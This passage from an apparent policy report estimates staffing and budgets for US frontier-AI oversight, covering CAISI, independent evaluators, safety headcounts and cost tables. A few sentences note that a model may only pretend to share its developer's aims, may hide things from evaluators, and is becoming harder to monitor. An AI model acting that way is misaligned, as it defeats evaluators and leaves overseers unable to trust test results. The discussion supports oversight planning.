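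Khan makes a related case for having the government do the assessments itself. Governments usually certify private assessors because there are too many products for them to examine, as with the cloud computing services that federal agencies use. Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. They would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests need. Anthropic accepts that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators.

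The case for private auditors gets stronger as the number of assessments grows. Amodei's November plan would require assessments before release as well as at release. If that doubled the number of full evaluations to 28 a year, the government would need 54 to 70 testers to run them all, but only about 27 people to supervise auditors on the same assumptions. Using IVOs would then reduce the government staff needed by 27 to 43 people. Congress could reasonably start with government testing and add licensed auditors if the work exceeded CAISI's capacity.

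### The private evaluators available now

Anthropic's existing work with outside evaluators gives some idea of the supply of evaluators. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access like that of employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

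Putting six evaluators inside each of the seven leading American companies would take 42 people and cost about $15 million a year, at $351,360 per evaluator. METR could not supply them all, since it had only a few dozen staff in 2025. In 2024 it secured about $17 million from a group of donors, enough to pay for just over a year of such a programme.

METR could grow with more money, but evaluators take time to gain experience. CAISI, UK AISI, the EU AI Office, private auditors and the AI companies all recruit from the same small group. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees, but that doesn't mean it has the expertise this work requires. Anthropic says evaluators must understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

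An audit law could therefore take effect before there were enough auditors. Anthropic's framework would require developers to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations, which Khan expects to take years to develop. Until those organisations exist, a licensing office would have to accept weak auditors or leave some companies without an auditor.

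### Keeping paid evaluators independent

An evaluator has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better.

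Anthropic's framework suggests three remedies that could work together. Companies could pay into a common fund, so that none could punish its evaluator by cutting the fee. Government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to companies at random, at least in the most serious cases, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

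Good evidence for a similar combination comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the state regulator in which some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. The new auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

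The same rules would probably help with AI, but less reliably. AI evaluators have no agreed standard to measure against, whereas a second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. If there were only three or four, and conflicts of interest excluded one or two from each case, few would be left to choose from.

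Pooled fees do not remove personal ties between evaluators and developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers. This is sensible but would make evaluation a less attractive career.

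Nguyen and colleagues would limit what industry money can pay for. Companies could fund shared testing tools, but only money from neutral sources would pay for writing the standards. Companies would also commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either, as they can now. September's White House safety accord covers audits and board oversight but does not change this because it is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

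Giving evaluators access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a government with a duty of secrecy. An agency that relied on private evaluators would therefore need a few technical staff with a legal right to read the full reports and enough experience to tell whether the removed evidence supported the published conclusions.

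## Safety teams at the frontier AI companies

An overseer that questions a developer's evidence will deal mainly with the company's own safety staff. Estimates of their number at OpenAI run from 15 to about 200, depending on which jobs count as safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together may have around 370 safety staff, nearly ten times the 39 people who would monitor the field and run tests under the Institute for Progress plan for CAISI. An overseer needs the power to demand answers and a few people who know as much as the company's experts, but it probably doesn't need as many staff.

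### Company headcounts

In the table, only the total headcounts for Anthropic and Meta come from the companies themselves. All the safety figures come from outsiders or the press.

| Company | Safety staff | Origin of the safety figure | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Outside count, 2025 | 5,300 in September 2026 (disclosed) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Outside count, 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | Outside count, 2025 | About 4,500 in March 2026 (press) |
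| OpenAI | About 200 | Columnist's estimate, 2026 | As above |
| Meta | 5 | Outside count, 2025 | About 79,000 at the end of 2025 (disclosed) |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Press report on 2025, unnamed sources | – |

The outside counts are from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole field. Anthropic's total comes from its share-sale prospectus, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies, so their own totals are harder to establish. Meta's total includes everyone at Facebook and Instagram.

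Anthropic has hired many people since the 2025 count of 40 safety staff, and some of them presumably work on safety. Dividing 40 by the company's later total of 5,300 staff would therefore give a misleading safety share of less than 1%.

The estimate of 200 for OpenAI comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which calls the count "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, reports that Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Subtracting the counts for OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with 70 in the field survey.

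The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety may be falling. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) discusses the company's reported plan to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If OpenAI reached that size and still had 200 safety staff, that share would drop from about 4.4% to 2.5%.

xAI's safety team had only two or three people. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in December 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, left two months later. xAI has since tried to recruit more safety staff, so the figure of two or three may be out of date.

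### Jobs that companies call safety

Companies use the word "safety" for at least four kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend. Other teams test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Security engineers protect model weights from theft, and content policy staff decide what content the product may produce.

Much of the disagreement about the size of OpenAI's safety staff probably comes from differing definitions. The field survey found 15 people, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety research. Siddiqui and colleagues write of "dozens" on teams that prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Olson's figure of 200 may include several other kinds of job, but Mentat notes that the column does not define "safety".

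A single company can also use the word "safety" in more than one way. xAI's small AI safety team was supposed to prevent major harms, but one of the safety jobs the company later advertised was to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to children. Both jobs matter, but someone who builds spam filters is unlikely to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon. An overseer would therefore learn more from a list of names and duties than from a total headcount.

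Job advertisements are a poor substitute for a headcount because, as Epoch AI points out, they show the roles a company wants to fill, not the people it employs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found 21 openings for chip specialists at OpenAI, which could have meant a large, growing team or a new one with no staff yet.

Publications are also a weak guide to how much of the companies' research is about safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that safety's share of the output was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety papers on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. They also objected that companies publish little of the research that makes their leading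 models more capable, so outsiders cannot work out safety's share of all research.

### A count of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety research worldwide in 2025, and another 500 were working on policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed the organisations, checked their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" of the headcount at each. The technical total has grown by about 21% a year.

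The growth rate is less reliable than the total, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early totals too high, so the estimated growth since then is too slow.

The 2025 total is probably too low. The survey leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that past revisions had always raised the figures, and inferred that the current total might need to rise by 50–100%.

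The survey seems to have undercounted staff at two government bodies. It counted 50 technical staff at UK AISI, but the institute said it had about 90 in August 2025. It also counted 10 people at CAISI, which seems to have about three times as many. If the survey undercounted the companies by the same proportion as UK AISI's technical staff, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta would have a combined 160 or so researchers, not the 90 it found. That is still less than half of Olson's total, so differences in definition must explain much of the remaining gap.

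CAISI's hiring plans would be large even for a field twice this size. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 148 people across four workstreams, about a quarter as many as the technical researchers in the survey. At 21% annual growth, the field gains about 127 people a year. CAISI could hire some of its staff from elsewhere, since a good hacker or biologist can learn to test models without having done alignment research. But if Congress funded the full plan at once, CAISI would probably have to take people from the companies, private evaluators or UK AISI.

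### Pay and revenue

OpenAI has advertised evaluator jobs at $200,000 to $370,000, so even the lowest salary is above the $195,200 ceiling of the ordinary federal pay scale. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. The salary alone is 2.8 times the federal ceiling.

Paying $285,000, the middle of OpenAI's range, to all 39 people who monitor the field and run tests would add only about $3.5 million a year to the $84 million budget, before any rise in benefits. The obstacle is mostly legal, since CAISI can't pay such salaries without special hiring authority.

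No agency can match the shares that AI companies give their employees. Nolan notes that press reports before Anthropic's share sale said the company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At that valuation, a small grant of shares could be worth more than a career's federal pay. The sale might help CAISI a little, though, because employees who have already made their money can afford to take a government job. They would probably have to sell their remaining shares first.

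Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $185 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to each oversight budget.

| Annual budget | Amount ($ million) | Time for Anthropic to bring in as much |
|---|---|---|
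| CAISI in fiscal 2026, including the loan | 15 | 2 hours |
| UK AISI, before the October increase | 80 | 10 hours |
| Institute for Progress plan for CAISI | 84 | 11 hours |
| FAS's CAISI+, high end | 155 | 20 hours |
| NRC request for fiscal 2027 | 892 | 5 days |

The $84 million agency would cost about half a day of one company's revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue over the previous year at $6.6 million per employee. At that rate, about 13 employees bring in enough to pay for 184 people at CAISI.

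Despite its revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Paying for the whole agency alone would have cost it $21 million, a quarter of the $84 million annual budget, and increased the loss by less than 4%. The largest companies could easily afford to fund oversight through fees. The comparison can't be used to estimate how many testers the government needs, which depends on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests.

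### Computing for safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had at times struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

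The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI says its capacity grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been only about 2% of the 2025 capacity. If a law requires companies to set aside computing for safety, it should define which work counts and set the amount as a share of current capacity, so that the share doesn't shrink as companies grow.

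The companies don't routinely disclose how much computing their safety teams get, so nobody can compare them properly. An overseer couldn't match a developer's overall spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. One percent of that is $50 million, almost nine times a full year's computing budget in the Institute for Progress plan. CAISI would have to use the developer's machines for its largest tests of closed models.

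### The case for matching the companies

Some people argue that an overseer needs a team comparable to the company's because it can't judge work that it couldn't do itself. The FAA's certification of Boeing's 737 MAX supports this argument, since the agency knew too little about the plane's flight-control software to ask the right questions.

Matching the companies' staff numbers may be impossible, however, and it isn't clear which number to match. The 148 workstream staff in the Institute for Progress plan would outnumber the 90 company researchers in the field survey, but would be only about 40% of Olson's count. Including the engineers who train the models, the companies have thousands of people.

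An overseer also has some advantages of scale, since it can run the same test on every company's model and reuse the software. Each company's staff mostly study their own models. UK AISI's findings on monitoring depended on comparing different companies' models.

The NRC's review of NuScale's reactor is a more realistic benchmark than staffing parity with the companies. The NRC spent about one hour on the review for every seven or eight that NuScale spent. Applied to Olson's 373 people, that ratio gives about 50 overseers, not far from the 39 in the Institute for Progress plan. But that ratio worked for the NRC because NuScale had to supply detailed evidence and prove its design acceptable, which no American law yet requires of AI developers.

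### The case for a small auditor

An auditor can be much smaller than the company it audits because it checks only a sample of the work. Suppose a company makes 200 claims about its models' safety, 20 of them are false, and the auditor checks 20 claims at random. The auditor has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim, and it can then examine the rest more closely.

If only one of the 200 claims is false, however, the same overseer has a 10% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that is careless about everything, but not one that is careful and hides a single dangerous result. The second case may matter more for frontier AI, since one undisclosed ability could cause most of the harm.

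An overseer can improve on random checks by asking for everything on one subject. Some Boeing delegates knew about a simulator test of a failure in the 737 MAX's flight-control software that the FAA didn't know about. A demand for all simulator tests of such a failure would have covered it. An AI overseer could ask for all of a company's internal results on biological weapons, including abandoned tests. One or two experts could read the results, but the overseer would need legal power to demand them. CAISI has no such power, so the argument for a small auditor doesn't currently apply to it.

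Penalties also have to be large enough to make a company answer honestly. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. With a 10% chance of the state discovering a false report, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which Anthropic brings in every 47 seconds. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $1 billion, based on the roughly $35 billion a year implied by Fried. At a 10% chance, the expected fine would be about $105 million, a little over half a day's revenue. A company might gain more than that by avoiding a week's delay to an important model, although it would also risk its reputation. The power to halt a release, together with protection for whistleblowers, would probably do more to keep a company honest than either fine.

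Sampling works best when a company has done plenty of careful work to sample, and xAI may have done little. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at its sister company X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with concerns. A government official would probably have had the same trouble. To learn much about Grok's dangers, an overseer would have had to test Grok itself. An overseer may therefore need more people for a developer with three safety staff than for one with 200, whereas matching the size of each company's safety team would give it fewer.

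## Why the estimates differ

Published budgets for overseeing frontier AI in the United States run from $20 million to $155 million a year. Most of the spread comes from the number of staff, which depends on what the overseer does, how many models it reviews and how thoroughly it reviews each one. Staff time per review is the hardest of these to estimate, because no government or AI company appears to have published a full account of it for any frontier evaluation.

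### The figures side by side

The table lists the estimates, the existing AI bodies and the regulators that people cite as precedents. Cells are blank where the source gives no figure. The figures for New York and California are rough guesses based on the duties in their laws.

| Body or proposal | Annual cost ($ million) | Setup cost ($ million) | Staff | Cost per head ($) | Jobs | Legal powers | Who pays |
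|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | 15 | | About 30 | 500,000 | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
| President's request, 2027 | 27 | | About 64 | 422,000 | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | | | | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 100 | | | | Tracking, testing, checking claims | Licensing auditors | Public funds, some fees |
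| FRONTIER Act | | | | | Checking claims, enforcement, emergencies | Rules, emergency orders | Limited fees |
| IFP, limited | 26 | | | | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
| IFP, equipped | 84 | | 184 | 456,000 | Tracking, testing, some emergency work | None | Public funds |
| CNAS | 59 | | 100 | 592,000 | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
| Mahmood | 50–100 | | | | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
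| FAS, CAISI+ | 67–155 | 155–275 | 80–150 technical | 838,000–1,033,000 | Tracking, testing, emergencies, research | None yet | Public funds |
| FAS, contractor-run centres | 20–50 | 10–25 | 38–58 | 526,000–862,000 | Testing | None | Public funds |
| FAS, small national laboratory | A few tens | | Dozens | | Research | None | Public funds |
| UK AISI | 80 | | 125–250 | 322,000–644,000 | Tracking, testing | None | Public funds |
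| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | 16 | | 71 | 225,000 | Testing, checking claims, enforcement | Access, fines, withdrawal of models | Public funds |
| New York (guess) | 6 | | 18 | 351,000 | Receiving reports, writing rules | Rules, penalties | Developers |
| California (guess) | 1 | | 3 | 351,000 | Receiving reports | Penalties | Public funds |
| NRC, 2027 request | 892 | | 2,606 | 342,000 | Licensing, inspection, emergencies | Licensing | Industry (85%) |
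| FAA aircraft certification | 379 | | About 1,500 | 253,000 | Approving designs, overseeing factories | Certification | Public funds |
| FINRA | 1,400 | | 4,200 | 333,000 | Writing and enforcing rules | Licensing, discipline | Brokerages |
| PCAOB | 400 | | 900 | 444,000 | Inspecting auditors | Discipline | Mostly listed companies |
| SEC | 2,100 | | 4,500 | 467,000 | Supervising markets | Rules, penalties | Fees on sales of securities |
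| Safety staff at four AI companies | | | 373 | | Work on their own models | | The companies |

Mahmood put CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 in March 2026, which is consistent with the figure of about 30 inferred from press reports. The cost per head for CAISI+ is its budget divided by its technical staff only. Dividing the budget by the probable total staff lowers the cost per head to between $609,000 and $752,000.

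At its high end, CAISI+ would cost 5.7 times as much as the President's request, with about 3.2 times as many people and about 1.8 times as much spending per person. Headcount therefore accounts for more of the gap. Much of the extra spending per person would go to computing and research rather than pay.

Among the AI bodies, a larger budget doesn't mean stronger legal powers. The EU's two enforcement units can fine a developer or take its model off the market, and they cost about a fifth as much as UK AISI, which can do neither.

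### The size of each difference

The next table gives the approximate cost of each choice that makes the estimates differ. Some rows overlap, so adding them all up would count some costs twice.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| How the figure was set | IFP's list of tasks, or the House's $20 million ceiling | 64 |
| Holding model weights | A secure government facility, paid for over five years, or the developers' own machines | 31–55 |
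| Pay | 184 people at an average of $195,200, or at NIST's $148,000 | 20 |
| Number of reviews | 28 full evaluations a year, or 14 | 18–24 |
| Enforcement | 30 to 38 extra staff, or none | 11–13 |
| Research | Half of the technical research staff in CAISI+, or none | 9–16 |
| Time allowed | One evaluation finished in 30 days, or in 90 | 7–9 |
| Private auditors | Government runs 14 evaluations, or supervises auditors who do | 5–8 |
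| Emergencies | Three desks staffed around the clock, or none | 5 |

The largest difference comes mostly from how the figures were set. IFP started from the administration's own list of tasks, while the $20 million in the House bill is a procedural limit. The estimates also differ because they were made at different times. IFP points out that the administration prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

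Estimates based on a peer's budget vary widely with the staff count and method used. At UK AISI's spending per person, the 184 people in the IFP plan would cost $59 million a year if UK AISI has 250 staff, or $118 million if it has 125. Matching the share of public spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI gives more than $300 million.

Of the choices about what the work includes, holding model weights is the most expensive. FAS warns that without a secure enough facility, CAISI+ could not safely host the models, which would severely limit its tests. The government has little computing power for classified work. In 2025, according to Mahmood, U.S. Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for such work. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks.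 The CAISI+ facility would need 128 to 512 chips, or about 5 to 18 times as many.

Giving the overseer enforcement, emergency and research duties would add $25 million to $34 million a year, not counting research grants. That alone could raise the $59 million CNAS estimate to $84 million or more, even if everyone agreed on the cost of a tester.

At 28 evaluations a year, the government's savings from using private auditors would rise to between $12 million and $20 million, but developers or their customers would pay for the auditors.

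### What one evaluation costs

FAS's memo on contractor-run centres comes closest to giving a published price. It implies that each evaluation would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million and take 24 to 30 person-months. These figures are planning assumptions, not records of completed work.

Standard tests cost far less to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives April 2025 prices for three of them: a set of difficult science questions, a set of hacking challenges, and the hardest level of a test for AI assistants. Running all three cost about $1,540 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $12 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The higher sum is about 0.1 percent of $1.3 million.

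Those models are old, and newer ones can cost more to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that reaching a given level of performance had become much cheaper, but that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen. Running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars. A government could still run hundreds of such tests for the price of one full evaluation.

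Most of the remaining cost is labour and secure computing, and a budget based on the price of running benchmarks would leave out nearly all of it.

How much an evaluation can show also depends on how long evaluators have access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) assumes that the number of evaluators stays the same, so longer access means more expert hours. With short access, evaluators can't design robust tests or draw out a model's full abilities, and they have little confidence in the results. Longer access requires more supervision from the company and may delay the model's release. A government can therefore save money with a shorter evaluation, but it will know less about the model when it has to make a decision.

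### A lean case and a demanding case

A simple formula shows how these inputs combine:

Staff = (developers × reviews per developer each year × person-months per review ÷ 12) + monitoring, enforcement and emergency staff

The annual budget is the result multiplied by $456,000, the cost per person in the IFP estimate. The last two columns show the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Lean | Demanding | Added to the lean budget by using the demanding value ($ million) | Saved from the demanding budget by using the lean value ($ million) |
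|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| Reviews per developer each year | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| Person-months per review | 12 | 30 | 6.8 | 27.4 |
| Monitoring staff | 5 | 20 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Enforcement staff | 4 | 38 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Emergency staff | 5 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **Total staff** | **24** | **173** | | |
| **Annual cost ($ million)** | **10.9** | **78.9** | | |

The lean case covers five developers that each release two major models a year. It assumes that a review takes 12 person-months, half the lower figure implied by FAS's memo, because testers can reuse much of their work on the developer's previous model. The fixed staff are five analysts, one team of four to write and apply rules, and one emergency desk open around the clock.

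The demanding case covers the seven leading American companies and three Chinese ones. It assumes four reviews a year because *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluators to work inside the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Each review takes 30 person-months, the upper figure implied by FAS's memo. The enforcement team is sized against the testers in the IFP plan, using the ratio of the EU's regulation unit to its safety unit. The case also includes three emergency desks and 20 monitoring staff, about half the number on the IFP team that both follows the field and runs tests.

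The size of the enforcement team matters most in the lean case, because ten fairly short reviews need only ten people. In the demanding case, the labour per review matters most. The number of developers, the number of reviews and the length of each review multiply one another and together account for 90 of the 149 extra staff.

The labour per review also has the widest plausible range. The METR team inside Anthropic has six people, or 18 person-months per quarter. If that were enough for each quarterly report, the demanding case would cost about $61 million instead of $79 million. At the other extreme, if each review took as long as the NRC's average reactor certification, even the lean case would need about 1,000 people and cost $460 million a year.

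Both totals are probably too low for a complete agency. Leadership and support staff would add roughly one person for every six to ten others, and neither case includes the international standards work that the administration wants. Paying for a secure facility over five years would bring the demanding case to between $110 million and $134 million.

The formula also spreads the reviews evenly over the year. The 100 reviewers in the demanding case could complete three or four reviews in an average month. If six reviews arrived together and had to be finished within the month, the overseer would need 180 reviewers.

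AI tools could reduce the labour. *GDPval* (2025) examined 220 tasks from ordinary professional work and estimated that, in the scenarios tested, experts could save time and money by trying a model's answers first and doing the task unaided only if none was good enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the study didn't cover the evaluation of frontier models.

If AI tools halved the labour per review, they would save about $23 million a year in the demanding case and $2 million in the lean one. They could help most with reading the hundreds of pages of reasoning that a test can produce. But a tool could miss what the tested model was hiding, so people would have to check the tool's work. UK AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests this checking will take more effort over time. Developers can also use the same tools to release models faster, which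 would mean more reviews.

### Pay, hiring and CAISI's loss of influence in 2026

A larger budget would help CAISI only if it could hire suitable people. Mahmood reports that a federal employee on the ordinary pay scale can receive at most $250,600 a year, including awards and bonuses. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. The government's personnel office can lift the ceiling for particular posts, and it already lets agencies skip most of the usual selection rules for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood considers attracting candidates harder than selecting them. Candidates from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies.

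Hiring takes time even when it goes well. UK AISI gained about 60 technical staff in the 15 months to August 2025. At that pace, CAISI would need about three years to grow from 30 people to 184, so it couldn't spend the full $84 million on the planned staff in the first year.

CAISI has also lost leaders and influence in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

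In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials, at least a tenth of the centre's staff, to the White House, where they would report to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director. ABC News reports that some people expect the change to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

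More money would not have prevented any of this, because the decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable depended largely on which officials and business leaders the President listened to. A lack of skill doesn't explain what happened either, since Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. No one in the government or the companies has to act on CAISI's findings, so doubling its staff could just produce more reports that nobody uses.

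Legal authority without staff also fails. The FAA had full power over Boeing's designs and still approved a flight-control system that it didn't understand well enough to question. The FRONTIER Act's regulator would have to write rules without any money to hire staff for the work.

Good staff can gain some influence without legal powers, as UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. But UK AISI also has close ties to the prime minister's office, so its influence doesn't show that spending alone is enough.

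### The argument for building capacity early

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make the strongest case for spending long before the government knows exactly what it needs. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later.

The estimates start from four assumptions. The first is that AI might bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such advanced AI systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will start too late.

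If these assumptions are right, preparing too much wastes some public money, while too little preparation could lead to a disaster or a panicked, badly designed law. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes the essay as calling for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keep governments' options open. Governments should be "not much concerned with the actual pecuniary cost" of realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Winter and Bullock worry instead about slowing innovation, and testing, reporting rules and whistleblower protections do little to slow it.

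Winter and Bullock go further on hiring than the budget estimates do. They want governments to employ more top experts than current duties require, so that enough are available if a dangerous model suddenly appears. Another suggestion is a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would cost less than employing them full time, but many of them would work for the companies involved.

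Even a moderate forecast can justify the sums in the first table. If an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, an $84 million agency would pay for itself by reducing the chance of that disaster by one-twelfth of a percentage point a year. Nobody can measure a change that small, but a competent agency could plausibly achieve it if someone acted on its warnings.

The same reasoning would justify $155 million or $300 million almost as easily, so it is little help in choosing between the estimates. To choose, Congress would have to ask what the next $10 million would add, which may be very little if the agency can't hire good testers any faster.

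Holding specialists in reserve uses scarce people as well as money. Few people do technical AI safety research, and those the government holds in reserve can't spend that time making models safer at a company or testing them for METR. Higher salaries would move some researchers into government, but wouldn't quickly increase the total number.

### The case against funding an agency before its task is known

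An agency given staff and powers may look for ways to use them. Bullock (2026) likens this libertarian worry to handing the government a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails, and concedes that abuse is possible. Bullock responds that elected officials should supervise the agencies and that the proposed powers are mild. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents. Clark supports their recommendations but doubts that mild powers would necessarily stay mild, since a determined government could make them much more forceful.

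Congress could fund a large independent tester and end up with an office that tells the President what he wants to hear. CAISI's history supports some of this worry, since its focus moved from safety towards national security and foreign competition when the administration changed. Writing CAISI's duties into law, as Obernolte's bill would, offers some protection, but it wouldn't force anyone to follow its advice.

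An agency without a settled task may also hire the wrong people. CAISI would need people who could judge auditors' work if Congress later required audits, but far more lawyers and reviewers if Congress chose licensing. A secure facility is the riskiest early purchase, because developers might never agree to put their model weights in it.

Hiring testers is safer, since every proposal needs people who can judge what a model can do. FAS would limit the risk by authorizing CAISI+ for five years, with milestones, and having Congress's audit office review its size after three. Congress could then correct a bad guess, although some of the setup money would already be spent.

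Waiting until the task is settled before hiring could also leave a regulator short of staff when its rules are due. The FRONTIER Act would give its regulator 180 days to issue rules, while UK AISI took eleven months to hire its first 30 technical researchers, even with money and strong political support.
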